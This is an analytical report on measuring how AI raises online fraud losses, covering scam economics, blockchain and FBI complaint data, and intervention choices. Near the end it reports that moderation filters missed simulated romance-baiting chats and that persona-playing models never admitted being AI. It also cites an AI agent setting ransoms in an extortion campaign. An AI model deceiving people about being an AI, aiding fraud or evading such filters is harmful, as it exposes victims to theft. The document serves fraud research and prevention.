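Everything so far has used single numbers, but the experts and trials behind a real estimate provide ranges. An expert's best guess is usually the value they consider most likely, and Murray and colleagues point out that combining such values directly is statistically unsound. If we multiply everyone's best guess and add a range at the end, that range is built around a product that isn't the average outcome and may not be the most likely one either.

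A small calculation shows how far off it can be. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of doubling the contacts, a 25% chance of leaving them unchanged, and a 25% chance of quadrupling them. Suppose AI also has a 50% chance of multiplying trust-building success by 1.5, a 25% chance of leaving it unchanged, and a 25% chance of multiplying it by 2.5. If the two effects are independent, the mean is the average of the nine possible combinations, weighted by their probabilities.

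| Specialists' capacity | Total from best guesses | Mean total | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $6.0m | $7.3m | $2.0m to $20.0m |
| 750 | $6.0m | $5.1m | $2.0m to $6.0m |
| 300 | $2.4m | $2.4m | $2.0m to $2.4m |

Without a capacity limit, multiplying the best guesses gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the small chance of a very large rise. With a capacity of 750, it gives too high a figure, because the limit caps the gang's good outcomes but not the bad ones. With a capacity of 300, the total is exactly $2.4m fifteen times out of sixteen, so more research on the chatbot would hardly change the estimate.

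The two effects may also be correlated. If a model that writes well improves both, large values will tend to occur together. If they always do, the uncapped mean rises from $7.3m to $8.5m, and the chance of a $20m outcome rises from one in sixteen to one in four. If a wider lure instead brings in people who are harder to win over, large values of one effect will tend to occur with small values of the other. If they always do, the uncapped mean falls to about $6.3m.

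A simulation can handle all of this if it does the steps in the right order. Each run should draw one value for every uncertain quantity, including K, and apply the limit before anything is averaged. It should also calculate the baseline and the AI case from the same draw, then subtract the baseline from the AI case. With separate draws, a run could compare a lucky year for the gang without AI to an unlucky year with it, and AI would appear to have reduced the harm.

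The average loss needs its own check because a few victims may account for much of the money. Suppose that 99 payers in 100 lose $20,000 each and one loses $1m. The mean is then $29,800, but about three in four samples of 30 payers would include no $1m loss and give a mean of $20,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method and recommend modelling extreme cases separately. Their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of individual cases, so the models probably understate the risk when a few cases are extreme.

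If nobody knows whether the compound can expand its specialist team, the limit is uncertain too. With even odds on 300 and 750, the mean total is $3.7m, but the compound either stays near $2.4m or averages about $5.1m. An analyst should report both outcomes with their odds, so that a reader who later learns how many specialists the compound has can tell which figure to use.

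## When automating a stage pays

Capacity limits how much AI can add to a criminal operation, but a gang will automate a stage only if that brings in more money than it costs. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, worked out much of this reasoning about a decade before ChatGPT, when they asked why people suffer so much less online crime than they could.

### Absurd emails as a filter

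Many scam emails offer a share of a hidden West African fortune, a story that most people recognize at once. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurd story puts off people who would reply but never pay. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but each person who replies takes hours of correspondence. Herley therefore expected a believable email to find more victims but earn less.

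How many people a scammer pursues depends heavily on the cost of a conversation. In one of Herley's examples, one person in a hundred would pay, and a payment is worth ten times the cost of a conversation. The scammer can guess who will pay, but not reliably. The most profitable plan is to pursue 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of those who wouldn't, because pursuing more of the first group would waste too much time on the second. If a conversation cost a tenth as much, the same formula gives 82% and 18%. The scammer would then have almost twelve times as many conversations and 2.4 times as many victims.

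There is little direct evidence that scammers choose absurd stories for this reason. The Cognition and Culture blog post *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counted the emails people send, not the ones that work. Newcomers may copy an old format because doing so is easy. The formula doesn't depend on what scammers intend, but it is still uncertain whether real scammers behave as it predicts.

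If AI can answer every reply for almost nothing, scammers no longer need an absurd story to filter out sceptical people, and they should switch to a believable one. This applies only if AI carries the conversation through to the payment, because a gang that hands victims to a person still needs a filter before the handover. Romance-baiting compounds seem to have used cheap labour in a similar way. They open with a "wrong number" text, which puts off few people, and workers do the screening in conversation.

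### Attacks that work but don't pay

A crime that works on some people can still lose money when criminals try it on everyone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to guess its owner's password. The name may open an occasional bank account, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth. Suppose each name costs $5 to find by hand, and one in 10,000 opens an account holding $1,000. A million names would cost $5m and open accounts worth $100,000. If AI could find each name for five cents, the search would cost $50,000 and the attack would appear profitable.

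The same reasoning applies to the choice of victims. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares criminals who put effort into each target with those who send one message to millions. Criminals of the first kind reach far fewer people, so they have to choose victims who are richer than average and need a way to identify them. This has given people of ordinary means some protection from tailored scams, but that protection weakens as AI reduces the effort each target requires.

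### The break-even chance

If p is the chance that a person pays, S the sum they would pay and c the cost of pursuing them, then pursuing them is worthwhile when

p × S > c, or p > c / S.

If a fraud brings in $100, spending $2 of a worker's time on a target breaks even when the target has a 2% chance of paying. Spending two cents on computing instead breaks even at 0.02%, or one person in 5,000. Herley's condition for pursuing everybody is the same rule, with p as the share of the whole population that would pay.

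In a large fraud, labour may already be cheap enough to pursue the best prospects. In the previous section's hypothetical compound, a person who passes screening is worth $200 on average, which covers a lot of a captive worker's time. Cheaper conversation matters more for the people whom screeners now drop. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying $20,000 is worth $2 on average. That probably wouldn't cover weeks of a worker's time, but it might cover weeks of replies from a cheap chatbot.

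### The costs that remain

Computing is only part of what a conversation costs. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the cost of an attack must include finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Scammers need accounts and identities, and launderers take a share of what victims pay. If a is the cost of accounts per conversation and m the share that goes to launderers, the rule becomes

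p > (c + a) / ((1 − m) × S).

Suppose an identity costs $80, within the range that insiders quoted, and lasts for 100 conversations before the platform closes the account. The identity then adds 80 cents to the cost of each conversation. If launderers take 20%, the gang keeps $80 of a $100 fraud.

| Who does the talking | Conversation | Accounts | Chance of payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | $2.00 | $0.80 | 3.5% |
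| AI at two cents | $0.02 | $0.80 | 1.03% |
| AI at no cost | $0.00 | $0.80 | 1.00% |

AI makes the conversation a hundred times cheaper but reduces the required chance of success by a factor of only about three and a half. Even if computing were free, the required chance would not fall below 1%. This minimum depends on the other costs, which AI could also change. It would rise if platforms learned to recognize automated chats and closed the accounts sooner, and fall if AI could produce identities that pass a platform's checks.

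Cashing out can limit a crime more than any of these prices. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why a stolen bank password is worth so little. The bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so the thief sends the money through a mule, who receives it and passes it on by an irreversible method. Mules often don't know they are helping a thief, and they bear the loss when the bank reverses the first transfer. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules* therefore identifies recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, as the bottleneck.

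A money mule can be used only once or twice before transfers start to fail. A gang with 100,000 stolen passwords and 50 mules can therefore empty 100 accounts at most, so an AI that doubled its supply of passwords would add nothing. The search for dogs' names would also need about 50 mules. Romance-baiting avoids part of this problem because the victims make the transfers themselves, often in cryptocurrency, which a bank can't reverse.

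Human specialists are another cost that AI may leave in place. In the invented compound, expanding the specialist team from 300 places to 750 raised victims' losses by $3.6m, or $8,000 for each additional victim handled. If launderers take 20%, the expansion pays for itself if handling one more victim costs less than $6,400. Most gangs would presumably pay that. If a compound stays short of specialists for years, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of people who have the skill, or whom the bosses trust with the money, than the cost of hiring them.

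### Payment in the spam trade

The hardest stage to replace may be payment processing, which the public never sees. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated the businesses behind spam emails for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam over three months of 2010 and placed more than 100 orders to find out who handled the money. Three banks processed the payments for over 95% of the goods.

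Most anti-spam work targeted the emails, but the sellers could cheaply replace much of what the emails relied on. A web domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and hosting that ignored complaints started at $30 a month. A merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, was much harder to get because it required setup fees, checks by several companies and a wait of days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks, but they moved to only one bank that the team had not already seen.

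These results measure how hard each part of the business was to replace, not how much the sellers spent on it. Spammers typically earned a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale, so advertising may have been the larger expense. An AI that did the spammers' work for less could have raised the profit on every sale, but it couldn't have helped a shop that had no bank. In one division of a scam compound, 87% of staff worked on conversations, so AI could also save a great deal of labour there, but the compound might still find a launderer harder to replace than a hundred chat workers.

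### Two estimates against later prices

Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits from automated spear phishing as part of their 2024 trial. They put the cost of building their tool at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour. Each automated email cost four cents for AI and one cent for web domains, plus a minute of labour at the average Russian wage. Each successful fraud brought in $136. The team lacked good data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so they used conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate businesses. At these rates, a gang would have to email 54,123, 10,213 or 2,859 people to recover its costs.

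Heiding and colleagues also estimate that AI becomes a better choice than human experts at around 5,000 targets, although their published inputs give a figure nearer 6,200. This differs from the break-even point, because at the two lower conversion rates both methods still lose money at that size and AI only loses less. The comparison also counts half an hour of expert time for every email, although the experts wrote a single email for a group of about 25 people. Dividing that half-hour among the whole group would have made the human email slightly cheaper than the AI one, with no tool to build. That advantage would last only as long as one email suited everybody on the list.

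Cheaper models barely change this result. With free AI, the middle break-even figure would fall from 10,213 people to about 9,960. Development time matters far more. Cutting it from 260 hours to 26 would lower the figure to about 1,020. Coding agents can now do much of this work, and scammers who buy ready-made software share the development cost with its other customers. The 2024 figures are therefore probably too high for a gang that starts today. But they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and including it would raise the break-even point.

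In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined attacks that AI had made possible, though some were still too expensive to use widely. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a security flaw and developing a way to use it. This explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to attack than one with ten million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper, so attacking the popular program pays better. AI that finds simple flaws cheaply could make the small programs worth attacking.

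One of their tests compared the cost of using AI and an older tool to search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. The older tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but over 30% of the items it flagged were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, with under 5% false alarms, but cost $60 to $100. The team calculated that AI was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. This assumes that sorting out the false alarms costs nothing and that there is a way to make money from the passwords. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites asking prices for stolen credentials of a fraction of a cent per dollar.

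Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make such attacks profitable eventually. By 2025 a small OpenAI model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. A further tenfold fall would cut the cost of the Enron search to between $6 and $10, and the password threshold to three or four cents. Part of their prediction has come true. In the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, an AI agent sorted the stolen data and calculated a ransom for each victim. The victims were organizations facing demands of at least $75,000, so the case shows that tailored extortion is practical against rich targets, but not that the same work pays when the target is one person's laptop.

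### Forced labour against computing

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was cheaper than AI, but the study gives no figure for either cost. In November 2026, Squire's ten models played both seller and buyer in 1,200 simulated sales for $18.12, or about 2.5 cents for each payment the simulated buyers made. Four models cost less than half a cent per payment. The insiders could still be right, because the simulated buyers usually paid by the third turn, while a romance-baiting conversation can last for months.

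A rough conversion makes the two easier to compare. Squire's total is 1.5 cents per conversation, or about half a cent per exchange of messages. For the four cheapest models it is less than a fifth of a cent. In a long chat, the model must also process earlier messages or a summary of them, so suppose each exchange costs five times as much. Suppose too that the victim and the persona have ten exchanges a day, and that a captive worker costs the compound $10 a day.

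| Who replies | Cost of one chat per day |
|---|---|
| A worker with 20 chats | 50 cents |
| A worker with 100 chats | 10 cents |
| The average model | 25 cents |
| One of the four cheapest models | Under 9 cents |

The AI figures are somewhat high because they include the simulated buyer's side, which a real scammer wouldn't pay for. On these assumptions, the insiders could easily have been right in 2025, when models cost more. By late 2026, the comparison depends on which model does the work and how hard the compound drives its workers. A worker who handles 100 such chats has to send about one reply a minute for 16 hours.

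The price of a simulated payment leaves out much of what a real scam would cost. Squire notes that a real version of her scam would also need a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. A scam that lasts weeks has further development costs, because the models need software to manage memory and timing. Gressel and colleagues had to build such software to keep up a week of chat.

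The insiders' comparison of labour with AI is also incomplete. Holding captives in a compound attracts raids, and Gressel and colleagues list lower exposure to the police as one reason to automate. But bosses who have already paid for a building and workers will compare AI only with the cost of keeping them. They also earn money from the workers through inflated charges and ransoms, so software might have to be much cheaper than labour before they gave that income up. The current mix of labour and AI is also cheap, because workers mostly paste messages into ordinary consumer accounts, while full automation would probably mean paying for each message.

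### Savings, new victims and new criminals

An estimate has to separate a gang's savings from its victims' losses. Suppose a gang runs the $100 fraud with the account and laundering costs above. Each conversation costs $2.80 with workers and 82 cents with AI. The gang can choose among three groups of people, and AI doesn't change how likely the people in each group are to pay.

| Group | People | Chance of paying | Worth to the gang per person | With workers | With AI |
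|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1,000 | 5% | $4.00 | Pursue | Pursue |
| Careful | 10,000 | 2% | $1.60 | Ignore | Pursue |
| Suspicious | 100,000 | 0.2% | $0.16 | Ignore | Ignore |

AI saves the gang $1,980 on conversations with the trusting group, but 50 people in that group lose a total of $5,000 with or without it. The additional harm comes from the careful group, who weren't worth a worker's time. With AI, 200 of them lose a total of $20,000. The suspicious group stays safe only because accounts cost money. If the gang paid only for two cents of computing, it would pursue them too and find another 200 victims.

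In this example, losses rise fivefold while the share of targets who pay falls from 5% to 2.3%. An analyst who tracked only that share would conclude that the scam had become less effective. A trial that recruited only trusting people would show no effect, because AI doesn't change any individual's chance of paying.

Lower costs can also bring in criminals who couldn't afford to start before. Herley considers a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. Even if the scam would be profitable in the long run, there is about a 60% chance that the money will run out before the first victim pays. At 82 cents an attempt, the same $10,000 covers about 12,000 attempts, and with the same success rate that risk almost disappears.

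New criminals add harm only to the extent that they take money existing gangs would not have taken. If a second gang approaches the same 11,000 people, some victims will pay both, but others will have no money left or will have learned to be suspicious. Multiplying the first gang's takings by the number of gangs would then overstate the losses. The calculation must account for how much the gangs' targets overlap, which a panel of specialists could estimate if trials and police records can't provide a figure.

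## Checking the estimate against recorded losses

A stage-by-stage estimate predicts how many people lose money, how much they lose and where they live. These predictions can be checked against complaints from victims and payments on public blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Neither kind of record directly measures what AI added, although people often quote one comparison as if it did.

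### Scams that pay AI vendors

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, looked for scams whose wallets had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools such as face-swap software and language models. Its head of cyber threat intelligence reported the results to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026).

| Measure | Visible payment to an AI vendor | No visible payment | Ratio | Type of figure |
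|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per scam | $3.2m | $719,000 | 4.5 | "On average", so presumably a mean |
| Revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 | Median |
| Transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 | "Average", so presumably a mean |

The company's own report, which Asia Times reprinted, has the same wording. Some retellings lost the distinction, and ForkLog called the daily revenue an average too.

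Dividing median daily revenue by mean daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. Dividing a median by a mean can give a meaningless result, so these figures don't establish that payments are the same size and that the whole difference in revenue comes from their number. For example, if three scams receive 1, 2 and 27 payments a day, all of $1,000, their median daily revenue is $2,000 and their mean number of payments is 10. The division then gives $200 per payment instead of the actual $1,000. The Chainalysis report puts the average scam payment in 2025 at $2,764, about twenty times the $138.

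The two results could still be in roughly the right proportion if a few huge operations distort both groups equally. The means alone allow another rough check. If both kinds of scam lasted equally long, the AI-linked ones took 4.5 times the revenue from nine times as many transfers, so their average payment was about half as large. Their payments would be larger than those to other scams only if AI-linked scams lasted less than half as long, and Chainalysis hasn't published durations. The evidence therefore points weakly towards more payments rather than larger ones.

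Chainalysis interprets the same numbers differently. Burns Koven reasonably takes the extra transfers as a sign that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, but also takes the extra revenue as a sign that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. Persuasion could be part of the explanation, but scammers would also collect more payments if they contacted more people or got each victim to pay more often. A blockchain has no record of the people who refused, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate from it. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further and concludes that the operations are "converting more" of the people they reach, which these figures can't establish.

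### Why AI buyers might earn more anyway

Large gangs buy more of everything, so they would be more likely to pay for AI even if it did nothing for them. Suppose there are 900 small gangs that take $400,000 each and 100 large ones that take $5.5m each. AI has no effect on either group's takings, but 5% of the small gangs and half of the large ones pay an AI vendor. The gangs that pay then average $3.1m, about 4.5 times the $680,000 average for the rest.

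Chainalysis' results for other tools suggest that something like this is happening. Scams that bought phishing kits took 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social-media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. Some of the kits probably cost less than $500, according to the report in Asia Times. If a $500 kit multiplied a scammer's income by 688, almost every scammer would have one. It is much more likely that the buyers are mostly serious operations, which would take more than casual ones even without a kit.

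The success may also have come before the AI, because a gang that has just had a good month can afford new software. Larger operations are also easier to link to a vendor, since thousands of transfers give investigators more chances to identify the operation's wallets and find a payment.

Hidden AI use has the opposite effect, making the ratio too low. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which puts their scams in the comparison group. If 15% of the scams in that group used AI undetected and took $3.2m each, the remaining 85% would average about $280,000, and the ratio would be 11 rather than 4.5. A compound whose workers all have ordinary ChatGPT accounts would count as having no link to AI, so ForkLog is wrong to describe the comparison group as scams "without AI tools". If most compounds use chatbots daily, as the insider interviews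 suggest, the ratio is closer to a comparison of gangs that buy from specialist vendors with gangs that rely on consumer products.

The comparison group is also changing. TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, scores AI adoption across crypto crime from 0 to 100. *AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged to Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. A smaller gap in next year's figures might only mean that more of the comparison group had started using AI.

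Because these biases work in opposite directions, the 4.5 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on uplift.

### Comparisons that would do better

Every blockchain payment has a date, so Chainalysis could compare a gang's takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor. It would also need data on similar gangs that hadn't yet paid one. If the buyer's monthly takings rose from $100,000 to $180,000 while those of similar gangs rose from $100,000 to $150,000, the estimated uplift would be 1.2 times (1.8 / 1.5) rather than 1.8.

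Timing is a further check. If a gang's takings were already climbing faster than those of similar gangs before it bought a chatbot, its success probably led to the purchase. And because trust-building usually takes weeks, a jump in first payments the day after the purchase can't come from victims the chatbot won over. The main practical difficulty is following a gang that changes wallets. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) linked victims' reports that shared a web domain, phone number, email or internet address, and connected over 30% of incidents to distinct campaigns. Shared details can mislead, though. Two addresses in one cluster belonged to Shopify, a shop-hosting company that unrelated sellers also use.

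**Languages that translation opens up.** Suppose a translation tool begins to handle Greek well, and romance-baiting complaints then double among Greek speakers but rise by only half among English speakers, whom the scam compounds could already reach. Relative to English speakers, complaints among Greek speakers have risen by a factor of 2 / 1.5, or about 1.33. Researchers should check that other frauds against Greek speakers didn't rise as much, since a new reporting website could produce the same pattern. They should also check whether complaints fell among speakers of other languages, because workers who write to Greeks have less time for everybody else.

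**Account bans.** An AI company knows when it banned a network's accounts, and a cryptocurrency-tracing company may know which wallets the network uses. Together they could compare the network's takings with those of networks banned later. They should count only first payments from new victims, starting several weeks after the ban, because earlier payments come mostly from people who already trusted the scammer. AI companies probably catch careless networks first, so the comparison networks should be ones the company had also identified but took longer to ban. The study should use delays that happened anyway, since delaying a ban on purpose would expose people to fraud. The comparison would measure the effect of a ban rather than the effect of AI. If a network opened new accounts the same day, the ban would have no effect, even if the network depended heavily on AI.

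**Holidays.** Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped notably during the week-long Chinese New Year public holiday, after Chainalysis adjusts for trends and seasons. The company presents this as evidence that the scams are based in East and Southeast Asia. The drop could also indicate how much the scams still depend on people, since it should shrink if software takes over the work. But it doesn't show whose absence causes it. Trafficked chat workers may get no holiday, so the missing staff could be specialists, managers or launderers. Payments may also fall because some victims are celebrating.

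### What the official totals contain

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has the largest set of official complaints. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9bn in losses from all internet crime. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2bn, most of which the FBI attributes to the scam operations in Southeast Asia. Romance-baiting can fall under either of two categories, depending on whether the complaint centres on the investment or the relationship.

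| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Investment losses | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn |
| Loss per complaint | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 |
| Romance complaints | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 |
| Romance losses | $653m | $672m | $929m |
| Loss per complaint | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own complaints, put investment-scam losses at $7.9bn in 2025, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. Victims can report to both the FTC and the FBI, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice. Ma and colleagues cite an FTC figure of $5.7bn as 2025 data, but the FTC published that figure in 2025 for losses in 2024. With the years corrected, investment-scam losses reported to the FTC rose by 39%, and those reported to the FBI rose by 32%.

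Reported losses grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it, so the later rise isn't enough to show that AI increased losses. Total losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2bn in 2020 to $10.3bn in 2022, or 57% a year, and then by 27% a year over the next three years. AI may still have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but we can't tell from the totals alone.

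The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to include a total for complaints that refer to AI, with 22,364 complaints and $893m in losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632m of this came from investment scams, about 7% of all losses in that category, and that the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. They probably undercount AI use, because a victim can't tell that a worker translated a message with a chatbot. But they don't measure uplift, since many of these victims might have lost the same money to a scammer without AI.

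Under-reporting affects all these totals, and some victims don't yet know they have anything to report. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of crypto investment fraud, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. The share among all victims may be lower, because the FBI looks for people it can still stop from paying. The share of victims who complain can also change over time. Investment complaints rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, but if the share of victims who complained rose from 10% to 13%, the number of victims grew by only 17%.

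The blockchain totals avoid this problem, but they rise after publication as Chainalysis finds more wallets. It first put 2024 scam revenue at $9.9bn and later raised that to $12bn. By January 2026 it had found $14bn for 2025 and expected the total to pass $17bn. Estimated growth in 2025 ranges from 17% to 72%, depending on which two figures are compared. Comparing the two first counts, or the revised 2024 figure with the projection for 2025, gives about 41%.

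Two reliable records can appear to conflict because they use different units. The average scam payment recorded by Chainalysis rose from $782 to $2,764 in a year, while the FBI's loss per investment fraud complaint fell by 14%. The Chainalysis figure covers single payments to all kinds of crypto scam worldwide, and the FBI figure covers everything a complainant lost to investment fraud. Both could be right if, for example, victims made fewer but larger payments.

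The main problem with recorded ransomware losses is that they are incomplete. The FBI recorded $32m in losses from 3,611 complaints in 2025, but this normally excludes lost business and repairs, and some firms give no loss figure at all. The baseline model by Murray and colleagues puts the annual harm from one kind of attack on small firms at $102m. Only about $21m of that is ransom, the part the FBI's total is most likely to include, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

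A fall in recorded losses after a raid can be misleading. After the messaging service Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a marketplace for scammers and launderers, sellers continued on other platforms, "their operations largely uninterrupted", according to Burns Koven. So payments to known wallets may fall after a raid because the gang has moved to wallets nobody has identified yet. Checking a whole region over several months is safer than checking one compound over a few weeks.

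### Reconciling the estimate with the records

The estimate for each stage implies a different pattern in the records. The analyst should write down these expected patterns before looking at the data, because almost any rise in losses can be made to fit the estimates afterwards.

| If AI mainly... | Complaints | Payments | Victims' languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends more lures | More reports of contact, many without a loss | More first payments, if later stages have room | Little change |
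| Translates into new languages | More from countries that scammers rarely targeted before | More from exchanges in those countries | A wider spread |
| Selects richer victims | Higher loss per complaint | Larger payments | Little change |
| Improves trust-building | A larger share of reports with a loss | More first payments | Little change |
| Gets victims to pay again | Higher loss per complaint | More payments per victim | Little change |

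The Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, a public website for reporting scams, includes reports from people who lost nothing, which few official series do. Ma and colleagues analysed 102,054 of its reports and compared types of scam by number of reports, share with a loss and median loss. Nearly half the reports about relationship scams involved a loss. This share is not a conversion rate per contact, because few people report a "wrong number" text that they ignored. A change in the share over time would be more informative, if people's reporting habits stayed the same.

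In the hypothetical compound, selecting the richest 300 victims and rushing all 750 each led to a total loss of $3.6m, but complaint records could show which one happened. If there were 1,000 such compounds and one paying victim in ten complained, the baseline would be 10,000 complaints averaging $20,000. Selecting the richest would produce 12,000 complaints averaging $30,000, and rushing everyone would produce 18,000 averaging $20,000.

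In the FBI's figures, investment complaints rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, while the loss per complaint fell. This counts against an estimate in which AI's main effect that year was to find richer American victims. Some of the fall may be due to the FBI's warnings, which the FBI estimates saved victims $226m in 2025, but adding that amount back would still leave the loss per complaint 11% lower than in 2024. The figures fit an increase in volume, but they would also fit growth in the number of compounds or in people's willingness to report.

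The analyst can check the size of the estimate with a simple identity:

change in recorded losses = change in baseline losses × change in uplift × change in the share reported.

Recorded investment losses rose by a factor of 1.9 between 2023 and 2025. If an estimate implies that AI's effect tripled over the same period, baseline losses and reporting together must have fallen to 63% of their earlier level (1.9 / 3). That seems unlikely because new compounds are still opening, so the estimate is probably too high, at least for American victims.

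The restriction to American victims matters because complaints from abroad made up less than 8% of the FBI's recorded losses. A victim in Kyrgyzstan is unlikely to complain to the FBI, so the FBI's figures would miss much of the harm that translation makes possible. Checking the effect of translation requires police records from the countries where the new victims live, broken down by language if possible. Payment records could also help, since the exchange where a victim bought the cryptocurrency can suggest which country they live in.

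The full check then runs as follows:

1. State which victims, countries and years the estimate covers, and choose records that match.
2. Predict the number of complaints, the loss per victim, the number of payments and the mix of languages, each with a range.
3. Adjust for the share of victims who report, and for the weeks or months between first contact and complaint.
4. Make the same predictions for a world where compounds grew but AI added nothing.
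5. Compare both sets with the records. If they fit equally well, the records can't support the uplift estimate, even if its total is correct.
6. If the estimate fails, look first at the stage whose predictions were furthest off, and test the revised figure on a different year or country.

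## Using the estimate to decide where to intervene

The stage where AI adds the most is not necessarily the best place to intervene. In the invented compound, AI doubled the contacts and made trust-building 1.5 times as successful, but did not improve extraction. Because the compound has only 300 specialist places, halving the contacts would not reduce victims' losses. Stopping half the payments would cut those losses from $2.4m to $1.2m, a reduction three times as large as the $0.4m a year that AI added.

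The value of a measure is the harm it prevents once criminals have adapted to it:

value = harm without the measure − harm with the measure, after adaptation.

Both terms are predictions for the same period. The first includes anything the gang would have done anyway, such as hiring more specialists. The table shows victims' losses before any adaptation. The strength of each measure is an assumption.

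| Measure | Losses with 300 specialist places | Losses with 750 places |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4m | $6.0m |
| Messaging limits halve the contacts | $2.4m | $3.0m |
| Safeguards take AI out of trust-building | $2.4m | $4.0m |
| Warnings make half the victims leave before the handover | $2.4m | $3.0m |
| Bank delays stop half the victims from paying | $1.2m | $3.0m |
| Launderers take a larger share | $2.4m | $6.0m |

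With 300 places, bank delays are the only measure that helps, but with 750, three of the measures are equally good. The choice of measure therefore depends more on the number of specialists than on AI's share of the credit at each stage.

### Accounts and laundering

Action against laundering can make some victims unprofitable to pursue, even though it doesn't directly reduce what victims lose. In the earlier example of a $100 fraud, a gang using AI pays 82 cents per conversation and expects to earn $1.60 from each person in the "careful" group. If launderers raised their share from 20% to 60%, the gang would expect only 80 cents per person and would leave the group alone. That would save 200 people a total of $20,000. Messaging platforms could have the same effect by closing accounts after 50 conversations instead of 100, which would raise the cost of a conversation to $1.62.

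These measures would undo the harm AI added to that fraud, although AI had no part in the accounts or the laundering. They would do much less against romance-baiting, where a person who passes screening is worth $200 on average, so another 80 cents hardly matters. Limits on messaging would have to reduce the number of people a compound can reach, not just raise the price. Action against laundering would have to leave the gang without a launderer or make growth less attractive. If the launderer took a 60% share, handling one more victim would bring the gang $3,200 instead of $6,400.

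### Model safeguards

An AI company can intervene by training its models to refuse criminal requests, by filtering messages, or by banning the people responsible. Refusals and filters work only if the text contains some sign of the scam.

Gressel and colleagues ran the filter test mentioned earlier on three tools that developers use to screen messages. They had GPT-4.1 write the 250 romance-baiting chats, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the chats. A chat counted as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it. The team also tested the tools on 250 simulated chats from each of two other scams.

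| Simulated chats flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting, for any reason | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Romance-baiting, for a correct reason | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting chats, all for the wrong reasons. In one, it classified a teasing compliment as harassment. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands. The other two tools mainly detect abusive language and missed every kind of scam. The romance-baiting chats also ended before anybody asked for money. The test is good evidence that filters of this kind, all from 2025 or earlier, can't protect the trust-building stage, though it doesn't rule out detection by other means.

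Asking the chat partner directly whether it was an AI worked no better. Gressel and colleagues tested three models playing a human persona, asking each one five questions about being an AI, 20 times per question. None of the 300 answers was an admission.

A company can also consider an account's activity over weeks or tips from others. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network it described in July 2026 after a lead from WhatsApp. Such evidence can justify a ban even when no single message looks criminal, but the ban's value depends on how quickly the gang finds a replacement.

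### Warnings during a long conversation

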